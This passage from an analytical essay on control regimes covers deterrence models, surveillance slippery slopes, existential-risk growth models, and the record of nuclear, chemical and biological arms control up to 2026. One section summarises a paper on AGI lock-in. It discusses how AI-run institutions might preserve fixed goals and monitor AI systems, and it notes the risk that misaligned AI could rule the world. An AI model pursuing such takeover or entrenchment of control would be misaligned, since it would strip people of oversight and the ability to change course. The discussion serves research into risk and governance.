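A temporary increase in police capacity can have a lasting effect. If all 100 owners were violating, the police would need the capacity to punish more than 20 for the expected penalty to exceed 1. Once fewer than 50 were violating, the original capacity of 10 would be enough again.

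Kleiman describes 1,000 commuters who can pay $10 a day to park legally or risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day, so when everyone parks illegally the expected fine is only $3. Four attendants would raise it to $12. He argues that ten might still be cheaper, because people notice a guaranteed ticket much faster than a 40 per cent chance of one, and the extra attendants could leave after a week instead of staying for months. A government shouldn't judge a crackdown by its first results, because the number of punishments rises at the start even if it will later fall to almost nothing.

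If no extra capacity is available, the police can concentrate what they have. Kleiman's blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) illustrates this with two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating is $15, and the police can punish only one violator. If both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. The police then announce that if both violate, they will punish Al. Al now complies, since he would certainly lose $15 by violating. Bob would then be punished if he violated alone, so he complies too, and nobody is punished.

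The police could publish a similar ordered list of the 100 kiln owners. The first ten would be certain of punishment, so they would comply. The next ten would then be in the same position, and so on to the end of the list. The order can be arbitrary, as long as people know their place in it. Kleiman warns against bluffing, because a threat the police fail to carry out makes the next one less believable.

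The list works less well if some owners can't be deterred. Each of them permanently takes up one of the ten places, and with ten such owners the police could not threaten anyone further down. The apocalyptic residual is probably too small to fill all ten places by itself, but owners who are careless, confused or unable to pay for compliance could fill them.

Concentration may also be the wrong choice for an inspector who does not yet know who is violating. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector with two parties to inspect. She should spend all her effort on one of them, chosen at random, if each extra hour raises the chance of detection by more than the last, and divide her effort if each extra hour raises it by less. Suppose she has four hours to inspect two workshops, and spending all four at one is certain to detect a violation there. If two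 hours at a workshop give a 25 per cent chance, dividing her time catches a violation 25 per cent of the time, while picking one workshop at random catches it 50 per cent of the time. If two hours give a 70 per cent chance, she should visit both.

*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) reports the one large field test of a priority order. It took place in a district of Lima that had 13,432 property taxpayers in arrears and could seize money from only about 400 bank accounts a month. The district warned half of the taxpayers in the experiment all at once, as usual. It ranked the other half each week, gave the first 400 a deadline of about six weeks, and moved others up as people paid. It seized money from 533 people under the new method and 531 under the old. Over five months the new method brought in 9.2 per cent more tax, or 7.5 per cent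 after a correction for a few very large payments.

This improvement falls far short of the complete switch to compliance that the theory predicts. People took time to respond to the threats, and some threats that the district rarely carried out worked almost as well as credible ones, which suggests that taxpayers weren't calculating as the model assumes. Five months is also too short to show whether a new equilibrium would last. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2025), the psychologist Tom Tyler stresses that deterrence works through people's own estimates of the risk, and he considers other approaches at least as powerful and cheaper.

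### Small changes that lead to large ones

A regime can also change through its own procedures. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2012) studies societies in which each set of rules determines who may choose the next one. In its opening example, which uses illustrative payoffs, an elite rules an absolute monarchy and would prefer a constitutional one.

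| Constitution | Who can change it | Elite's payoff | Middle class's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy | Elite | 2 | 1 |
| Constitutional monarchy | Middle class | 3 | 2 |
| Democracy | Middle class | 1 | 3 |

The elite and the middle class would both do better under a constitutional monarchy than under an absolute one. But the constitution would give the middle class enough power to introduce democracy, which the elite likes least. An elite that cares enough about the future therefore keeps the absolute monarchy.

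Acemoglu and colleagues derive the general condition that an arrangement is stable if the people with the power to change it prefer no other stable arrangement to it. We can apply this to absolute monarchy, constitutional monarchy and democracy by working backwards. Democracy is stable because the middle class controls it and likes it best. Constitutional monarchy is unstable because the middle class would leave it for democracy. Absolute monarchy is stable because the elite prefers only constitutional monarchy to it, and constitutional monarchy is unstable.

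Suppose a society has no surveillance, and a limited version would make it safer. Voters value no surveillance at 3 a year, limited surveillance at 5 and unlimited surveillance at 0. The security agency prefers more surveillance to less. If limited surveillance gives the agency enough influence to extend its powers, the agency will do so, and voters who foresee this will refuse even the limited version. They remain exposed to a catastrophe that everyone, including the agency, would like to prevent.

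Voters who value each year 95 per cent as much as the one before should accept limited surveillance if it will last at least 18 years before becoming unlimited. If it could instead become unlimited with the same probability each year, they should accept it as long as that probability is below about 3.5 per cent. Voters who value each year 99 per cent as much as the one before should insist on a probability below 0.7 per cent, because they care more about the permanent loss once surveillance becomes unlimited.

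The condition suggests two ways to make limited surveillance stable. The more obvious is to prevent the surveillance from changing who controls the rules, for example by requiring a referendum before the agency gets any new power. Voters could then safely accept limited surveillance, because they would never agree to the unlimited kind.

Limited surveillance can also last if expanding it would set off a further change that the agency wants to avoid. Suppose an agency with unlimited powers would frighten the army into a coup, and the agency would like military rule least of all. Unlimited surveillance is then unstable, so the agency stops at the limited version. But relying on this deliberately would be reckless, since an agency that misjudged the army would bring about the worst outcome.

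This analysis assumes that people foresee where each step leads and that the rules determine who actually has power. A slippery slope is more dangerous when neither is true. Voters may come to accept more surveillance after living with some of it. An agency that can intimidate parliament doesn't need a legal right to extend its own powers, and a referendum requirement won't stop it if it is willing to break the law.

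### Technology and the money to control it

New technology may change what a control regime has to control, even if its rules stay the same. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, 2024) models a society in which technology raises both consumption and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe. The society can give up some consumption to reduce that chance. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them, while survival matters more because they have a better future to lose. They therefore give up a growing share of their potential consumption.

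A simplified version shows how risk can rise and then fall. Let *A* be the level of technology and *x* the share of potential output that people consume, so consumption is *Ax*. Suppose the hazard is proportional to *Ax*², and the value of an extra unit of consumption is inversely proportional to the square of consumption. If we treat the value of survival as constant, reducing *x* slightly causes a loss from lower consumption proportional to 1/(*Ax*²) and a gain from greater safety proportional to *Ax*. The loss and gain are equal when *x*³ is proportional to 1/*A*².

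A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, so *x* stays at 1 and the hazard rises with *A*. Once people start giving up consumption for safety, each eightfold increase in *A* cuts *x* to a quarter. Consumption then doubles, since 8 × 1/4 = 2, and the hazard halves, since 8 × 1/16 = 1/2. If *A* keeps growing at a steady rate, the total hazard over all time is finite, so civilisation has a chance of surviving forever.

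In this version, faster growth lowers the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose the hazard peaks at 0.1 per cent a year. If technology then advances by 2 per cent a year, the hazard halves every 105 years, and the total chance of catastrophe after the peak is about 14 per cent. With 4 per cent growth, the hazard halves every 53 years and the total chance is about 7 per cent, because society passes through the same levels of technology but spends half as long at each. If technology stopped advancing at the peak, the hazard would stay at 0.1 per cent a year and society would eventually be destroyed.

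The result assumes that the hazard comes from the level of technology, not the speed of change. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can raise total risk if it adds enough danger itself. In the simplified version, this happens if doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly hazard at each level. That seems possible if a regime needs years to write rules and train inspectors for each new technology. Rival states face a similar problem when the time they have to respond shrinks but their agreement stays the same.

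### Does spending buy enough safety?

The model also assumes that money reduces danger faster than technology increases it. If the hazard were proportional to *A*²*x*² instead, the best policy would be to spend all the gains from growth on safety. People would never become richer, and the spending would only keep the hazard constant, so a catastrophe would still happen eventually.

In Kaplan's staffing formula, halving the share of plots that agents miss takes about twice as many searching agents. If the number of capable actors, *E*, grows by 5 per cent a year, the number of agents must therefore grow about as fast to keep the hazard constant. At that rate, a country that began with one worker in 1,000 as an agent would need its whole workforce as agents after about 142 years. More wealth doesn't solve this, because a richer country has no more people to hire. The country would need machines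 or methods that made each agent far more productive, or a different kind of protection.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell also assume that society as a whole chooses how much to spend on safety. If ten equal countries decided separately, each would ignore the nine-tenths of the benefit that went to the others. In the simplified version, *x*³ would then be ten times as large as it should be, *x* about 2.2 times as large, and the hazard about 4.6 times as large. The hazard would still fall as technology advanced, so free-riding on this scale would make the dangerous period much worse but not permanent. This conclusion does not cover a world that never spent anything on safety.

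If the money pays for surveillance, the hazard of oppression doesn't shrink along with the hazard of extinction. In the earlier two-hazard model, the hazard of oppression would approach 0.5 per cent a year as control became complete, so the sum of the two hazards over all future years would be infinite. Growth could make civilisation safe in the long run only if much of the spending went to protection that needs little surveillance, or if society found a way to keep reducing the hazard of oppression as well.

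### Regimes that last too long

Persistence, so far treated as desirable, becomes a danger if the regime is oppressive or enforces rules that no longer make sense. Caplan thought that leadership succession undid the Soviet and Maoist systems. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove succession and most other sources of change. An institution run by such systems could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. One of their examples of such a goal is enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

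They first consider how an institution could preserve its goals. Written laws are ambiguous in situations their authors didn't foresee. An institution could instead store AI systems that had the intended values and consult them when something new came up. Digital copies can be compared and repaired, so errors needn't accumulate. Suppose 11 copies each have a 1 per cent chance of corruption every year, independently, and the institution restores them annually from the majority. The chance that most of them fail in the same year is about 4 in 10 billion, or about 0.04 per cent over a million years.

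The institution must then act on those goals. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but the institution could use AI systems for every job it needs for its survival. It could test these systems in simulated situations and perhaps inspect their reasoning directly. Systems that learn on the job might gradually acquire different values. To prevent this, the institution could reset them often, have fresh copies supervise them, and put difficult decisions to a vote among copies with different experience.

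Finally, a regime lasts only if nobody can destroy it. *AGI and Lock-in* considers an institution that already has uncontested economic and military power. It could keep spare copies of everything across the Earth, and later on other planets, so that no local disaster would destroy it. It could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons, creating a rival or settling space beyond its reach. The main remaining threats would be the eventual exhaustion of resources and a more powerful alien civilisation.

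The second step is probably the weakest. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that when they wrote, nobody knew how to reliably give advanced AI systems the intended goals. They suspect that people could solve this problem with enough time and effort, and they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. If people never solve it but keep building more capable systems, they think misaligned AI would probably rule the world instead.

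Majority votes also remove only random errors. If one corruption in 100 came from a flaw that all 11 copies shared, the chance of them all failing at once would be 0.01 per cent a year, and the median time to failure would be about 6,900 years. That is longer than any government has lasted, but far short of millions of years. An institution could avoid situations that might change its values by banning some kinds of philosophy, or even by halting technological progress. If it halted progress too early, though, it might be unable to escape the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

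The argument also depends heavily on the assumption of uncontested power. Several armed rivals could keep disrupting one another no matter how well each preserved its own goals. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution could last this long if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, but they mostly leave open whether anyone would want to. A control regime strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would come uncomfortably close to having uncontested power, because it would already have to stop people everywhere from building weapons.

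### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Besides limiting abuse, expiry dates give a society regular chances to replace outdated rules. The best interval between renewals depends on how that benefit compares with the danger of a mistaken lapse. Suppose that good rules have a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming obsolete, and that obsolete rules add 1 per cent a year to the risk of an irreversible outcome until parliament replaces them at the next renewal. Suppose also that parliament mistakenly lets the regime lapse at 2 per cent of renewals, and that each such lapse has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Each renewal then carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe.

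| Time between renewals | Added hazard from obsolete rules | Added hazard from mistaken lapses | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.02% | 0.20% | 0.22% |
| 3 years | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| 10 years | 0.21% | 0.02% | 0.23% |

The best renewal interval here is about three years. Parliament should renew the rules more often if technology advances faster and they become obsolete sooner, and less often if a lapse becomes more dangerous.

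Under a scheduled review, unlike an expiry date, the rules stay in force unless a majority in parliament changes them. This makes mistaken lapses rarer, but it also lets bad rules survive through inertia. If annual reviews caused a tenth as many lapses and replaced obsolete rules only half the time, the total would be about 0.09 per cent a year, lower than with any expiry date in this example. But the example assumes that parliament is free to act. If the controllers can block a majority, a review changes nothing, whereas an expiry date at least ends their legal authority. This is a reason to let the strongest powers expire and to rely on reviews only for licensing and basic inspections.

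The technology that could lock in a set of rules could also lock in a procedure for changing them. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, and it includes democratic decision-making among its examples of goals that AI could preserve. An automated regime might enforce its ban between votes and give up its powers if it lost a vote. Such a regime could be trusted only if its electoral roll could be, because anyone who could decide who counts as a voter could keep the regime in force forever.

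## How actual control regimes have performed

Governments have tried for decades to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the results are a rough test of the models. But none of these control regimes has faced a weapon with which one person could end civilisation. Most of the evidence is also about states, which usually have more to lose from punishment than Bostrom's apocalyptic residual does.

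| Regime | Rule | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | States without nuclear weapons may not divert civilian material to make them | International inspectors | The inspectorate's board, then the UN Security Council |
| New START (2011–2026) | The United States and Russia each deploy at most 1,550 warheads | Mutual inspections, exchanges of data, satellites | The other party |
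| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | No member may make, hold or use chemical weapons | International inspectors | The members together, then the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | No member may make or hold biological weapons | Each state's own intelligence | The Security Council, after a complaint |

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Smaller amounts might be enough. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already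 short of money.

The glossary also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. An earlier edition, available from the NRC, sets out how quickly inspectors aim to detect a diversion in countries where they haven't ruled out secret nuclear work.

| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
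| The same, as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the goal is longer than the time a state needs. Suppose inspectors come every 30 days and the work takes 10 days. If the state starts on a random day, a visit interrupts the work only a third of the time, and if it starts just after a visit, it finishes 20 days before the next one. Gan's fixed standard for inspectors had the same flaw. But the estimates leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble a bomb, so a late discovery might still be useful.

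The IAEA also has a lot to monitor. According to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*, about 250,000 significant quantities of nuclear material are under safeguards, and over the past year inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 sites, or about ten days per site.

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors checked almost only what governments declared. They visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Because an attacker can choose his route, good controls on declared material achieved little while nobody was checking for undeclared plants.

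The agency responded with a reform programme that led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol give inspectors more information and access to more places, so that inspectors can check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. The agency now maps the plausible routes by which each country could acquire one significant quantity of nuclear material, including routes through secret plants. By the end of 2019, it had country-wide inspection plans for 131 states (IAEA, 2020).

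If the agency concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can inspect some plants there less often. Tsebelis would expect trouble if an inspector relaxes after good behaviour. The agency relies on its wider access to make up for the fewer visits, but no public case yet shows whether it does.

In North Korea, inspectors detected a likely violation early, but the response did not stop the country from building a bomb. Soon after inspections began in 1992, measurements by the International Atomic Energy Agency showed that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused access to two suspect sites and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a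 bomb. The agency has had no inspectors there since 2009.

The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire. As in Gan's model, a threat deters poorly if carrying it out would be a disaster for the country making it.

### Inspection and bombing in Iran

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

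Inspectors regained some access, and by November 2025 they had visited many of the sites that the bombing had missed, according to a statement to the agency's board by its director general, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). The day after his statement, the board demanded more information and Iran cancelled the agreement on how inspections would resume. A second American and Israeli attack on 28 February 2026 stopped the visits again. After a ceasefire and a memorandum between Washington and Tehran, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported in June that inspections would go ahead. American attacks later resumed, and by mid-November inspectors had reached only the Bushehr power station, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

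The main worry is the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent that Iran held before the first attack. At 60 per cent it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, though Iran would normally enrich it further for weapons. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but it has now gone 17 months without checking this stock. It believes that more than 200 kg is still at Isfahan, where satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the storage tunnels early this year. According to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no sign of Iran rebuilding the bombed plants, but that nothing could replace access.

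In September 2026, the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. A similar report in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions. That is unlikely to happen again, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any action. Baruch had wanted to abolish this veto. The two countries also opposed putting Grossi's October briefing on the agenda, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026), though the veto doesn't apply to such votes.

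The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. It needed no vote, and it badly damaged the plants. But afterward the agency could no longer verify Iran's nuclear material, most of which inspectors had verified before the attack. In the MAIM argument, sabotage is a way to gain time for better verification, but in Iran it has so far led to much less verification.

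Iran told the agency in February that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument about the danger of inspection, because a report on what had survived, and where, would help anyone planning another attack. Iran may also be hiding a diversion, or withholding access so that it can trade it later, since its president has offered inspections as part of a wider deal. Iran would refuse inspections under any of these motives, so the case can't show which is at work. Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that four Western governments had accused Iran of "stonewalling".

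### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads.

Suppose one side secretly added warheads to a tenth of its missiles. Ten counts, each of one randomly chosen missile, would have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of exposing it. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter. A 65 per cent chance would be poor protection against a single catastrophic act, but a few extra warheads change little between countries that already have so many. Satellites and exchanges of data also provided further checks.

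Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying he couldn't let Americans inspect nuclear sites while they sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base two months earlier, so his objection may have been more than a pretext. Data exchanges then stopped too.

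Yet both governments said they were still keeping to the limits (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). If they were, their restraint is hard to explain with models in which restraint depends on a high chance of being caught. The limits may have been close to what each side wanted anyway. Each side could also still count silos and submarines by satellite, though not the warheads inside a missile.

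New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding agreement has replaced it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. The United States and Russia also agreed to restore high-level military contacts. In late September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a successor were overdue (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Washington wants any new treaty to include China, which refuses because its arsenal is much smaller.

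Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warned in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that each side may now load hundreds more warheads for fear that the other is doing so. This fits the milder version of the arms game, so restoring even modest inspections might be worthwhile if it calms that fear.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. This is probably the greatest success of any regime discussed here, but the task suited inspectors because the owners had declared their stocks and took decades to destroy them.

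The Chemical Weapons Convention's failures involved weapons that governments kept back or made later. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017. In March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies it. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that Syria's air force had carried out several chemical attacks after that, including one in Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people.

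The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined. Any member may demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. Sigmund's second-order free-rider problem is one explanation, since the member that makes the demand bears the diplomatic consequences while every member shares the benefit. Governments may also fear that their own secret sites would be inspected next. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in, and the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might need a visit. The convention remains in force, with 193 members.

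The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped create it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, largely through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a leak from the plant, but the treaty's only formal remedy was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak.

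Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. This objection reflects the trade-off between transparency and security. A working group reopened the question after 2022, but the convention still has no inspectorate.

Inspections may not explain the whole difference between the two treaties. A pathogen can be grown from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines, so inspectors might have missed Biopreparat just as they missed Iraq's secret plants. The biological treaty's record also doesn't fit the prisoners' dilemma well. In that model, every member should have armed without monitoring, but most apparently didn't, and the United States had renounced its own programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. Biological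 weapons were probably worth little to most governments. The dilemma does describe the few that wanted them, and any one of those could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. In 1989, members had murdered a lawyer working against the group, along with his wife and baby son. Police found one of the group's badges in his home but treated the case as a disappearance. In June 1994, the group used the same nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police there suspected a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was among the victims.

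The rules and institutions help to explain this. Aum was a registered religious corporation, and officials were wary of appearing to persecute a religion. Japan's police are organised by prefecture, so three different forces were responsible for the murder, the Matsumoto attack and the group's main compound. No law specifically banned making the nerve agent. By late 1994, police had chemical evidence that linked the compound to Matsumoto. They planned a large raid for 22 March, but the group learned that a raid was coming and attacked on 20 March.

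Kaplan assumed that a plot never succeeds once agents have found it. Here the police had found the group, but it attacked before they acted because they spent months preparing their response. The false suspicion in Matsumoto also delayed them, as Kaplan's model of false leads would predict. The case also supports licensing, which creates an offence that police can act on before an attack. Parliament banned the nerve agent within weeks of the subway attack, and in 1996 it made it easier for police forces to work outside their own prefectures. Since 2000, the authorities have kept the group and its successors under surveillance through orders that last up to three years, which they have renewed each time.

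Aum complicates the estimates of *P*, the chance per year that a capable actor ends civilisation. It had money, trained scientists and leaders who spoke of an apocalypse, but its attempts to use biological agents failed, and the police didn't recognise them as attacks. So wanting a catastrophe and having some expertise doesn't ensure success. But Aum was one group using 1990s technology, and *P* could be much higher for a technology that made the work easy.

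### The telephone records programme

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, with the approval of a secret court. From 2006, the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect bulk records of Americans' phone calls, which showed who called whom, when and for how long. Under the court's rules, the NSA could search the records only for numbers it had specific reason to link to terrorism.

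In early 2009, the government told the court that the NSA had been checking incoming records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers. Only 1,935 of them, about 11 per cent, met the standard. The judge, Reggie Walton, found that the agency had broken the rules so often that this safeguard had never worked effectively. For several months, he required the NSA to get the court's approval for each search. The public learned of this only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013.

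The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded in January 2014 that Section 215 didn't authorise the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. It also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015 that the collection was unlawful. Congress let Section 215 expire on 1 June and the next day passed a law that ended bulk collection from that November. The NSA later gave up the narrower programme that replaced it.

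Hadfield and Weingast's argument fits this sequence well. The court's rule was clear, but few people could see violations and react to them. The court depended on the agency to report its own mistakes, a weak version of Hurwicz's ring of guards. The expiry date mattered in 2015 because opponents only had to withhold their votes. But Congress had renewed the same power several times while the programme was secret, so an expiry date achieves little without information. The nine years of bulk collection were an abuse of power but not oppression in the sense used here, because judges, voters and Congress could still restrain the controllers, and eventually did.

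### Missing violations and a small sample

The historical record is too small to give more than a rough estimate of how well controls work. At least five members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have done secret work towards nuclear weapons: Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. Only North Korea is known to have built one, which suggests a control effectiveness of 80 per cent. With only five cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 99.5 per cent. Inspections also don't explain all four of the other cases. War stopped Iraq's programme, Israeli bombs destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Libya gave up its programme after American and British pressure.

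A regime would have to stop about 750 independent attempts without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it stops at least 99.6 per cent of attempts, the rate that Sotos's inputs would require. No regime of this kind has nearly that many known cases.

The count also leaves out programmes that nobody detected. If inspectors expose five secret programmes, there may have been six or fifty. Kaplan could estimate a detection rate for terrorism because attacks that succeed are visible, but a government can keep a secret arsenal for decades without using it. If the Soviet scientist had not defected, the biological treaty's record in the 1980s might still look fairly good. Successful deterrence is just as hard to see, because a government that wanted a bomb but gave up the idea for fear of inspectors might leave no trace.

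States choose which treaties to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel is believed to have them. A high compliance rate among members therefore partly reflects which states chose to join.

The nuclear and chemical regimes are uncertain guides for new technologies. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) use them as precedents for a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train AI systems. They expect that regulators would have to revise the limit quickly, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train equally capable systems. The older regimes have revised their rules slowly. The IAEA's quantities for uranium date from 1980, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of controlled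 chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect and 20 months after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury.
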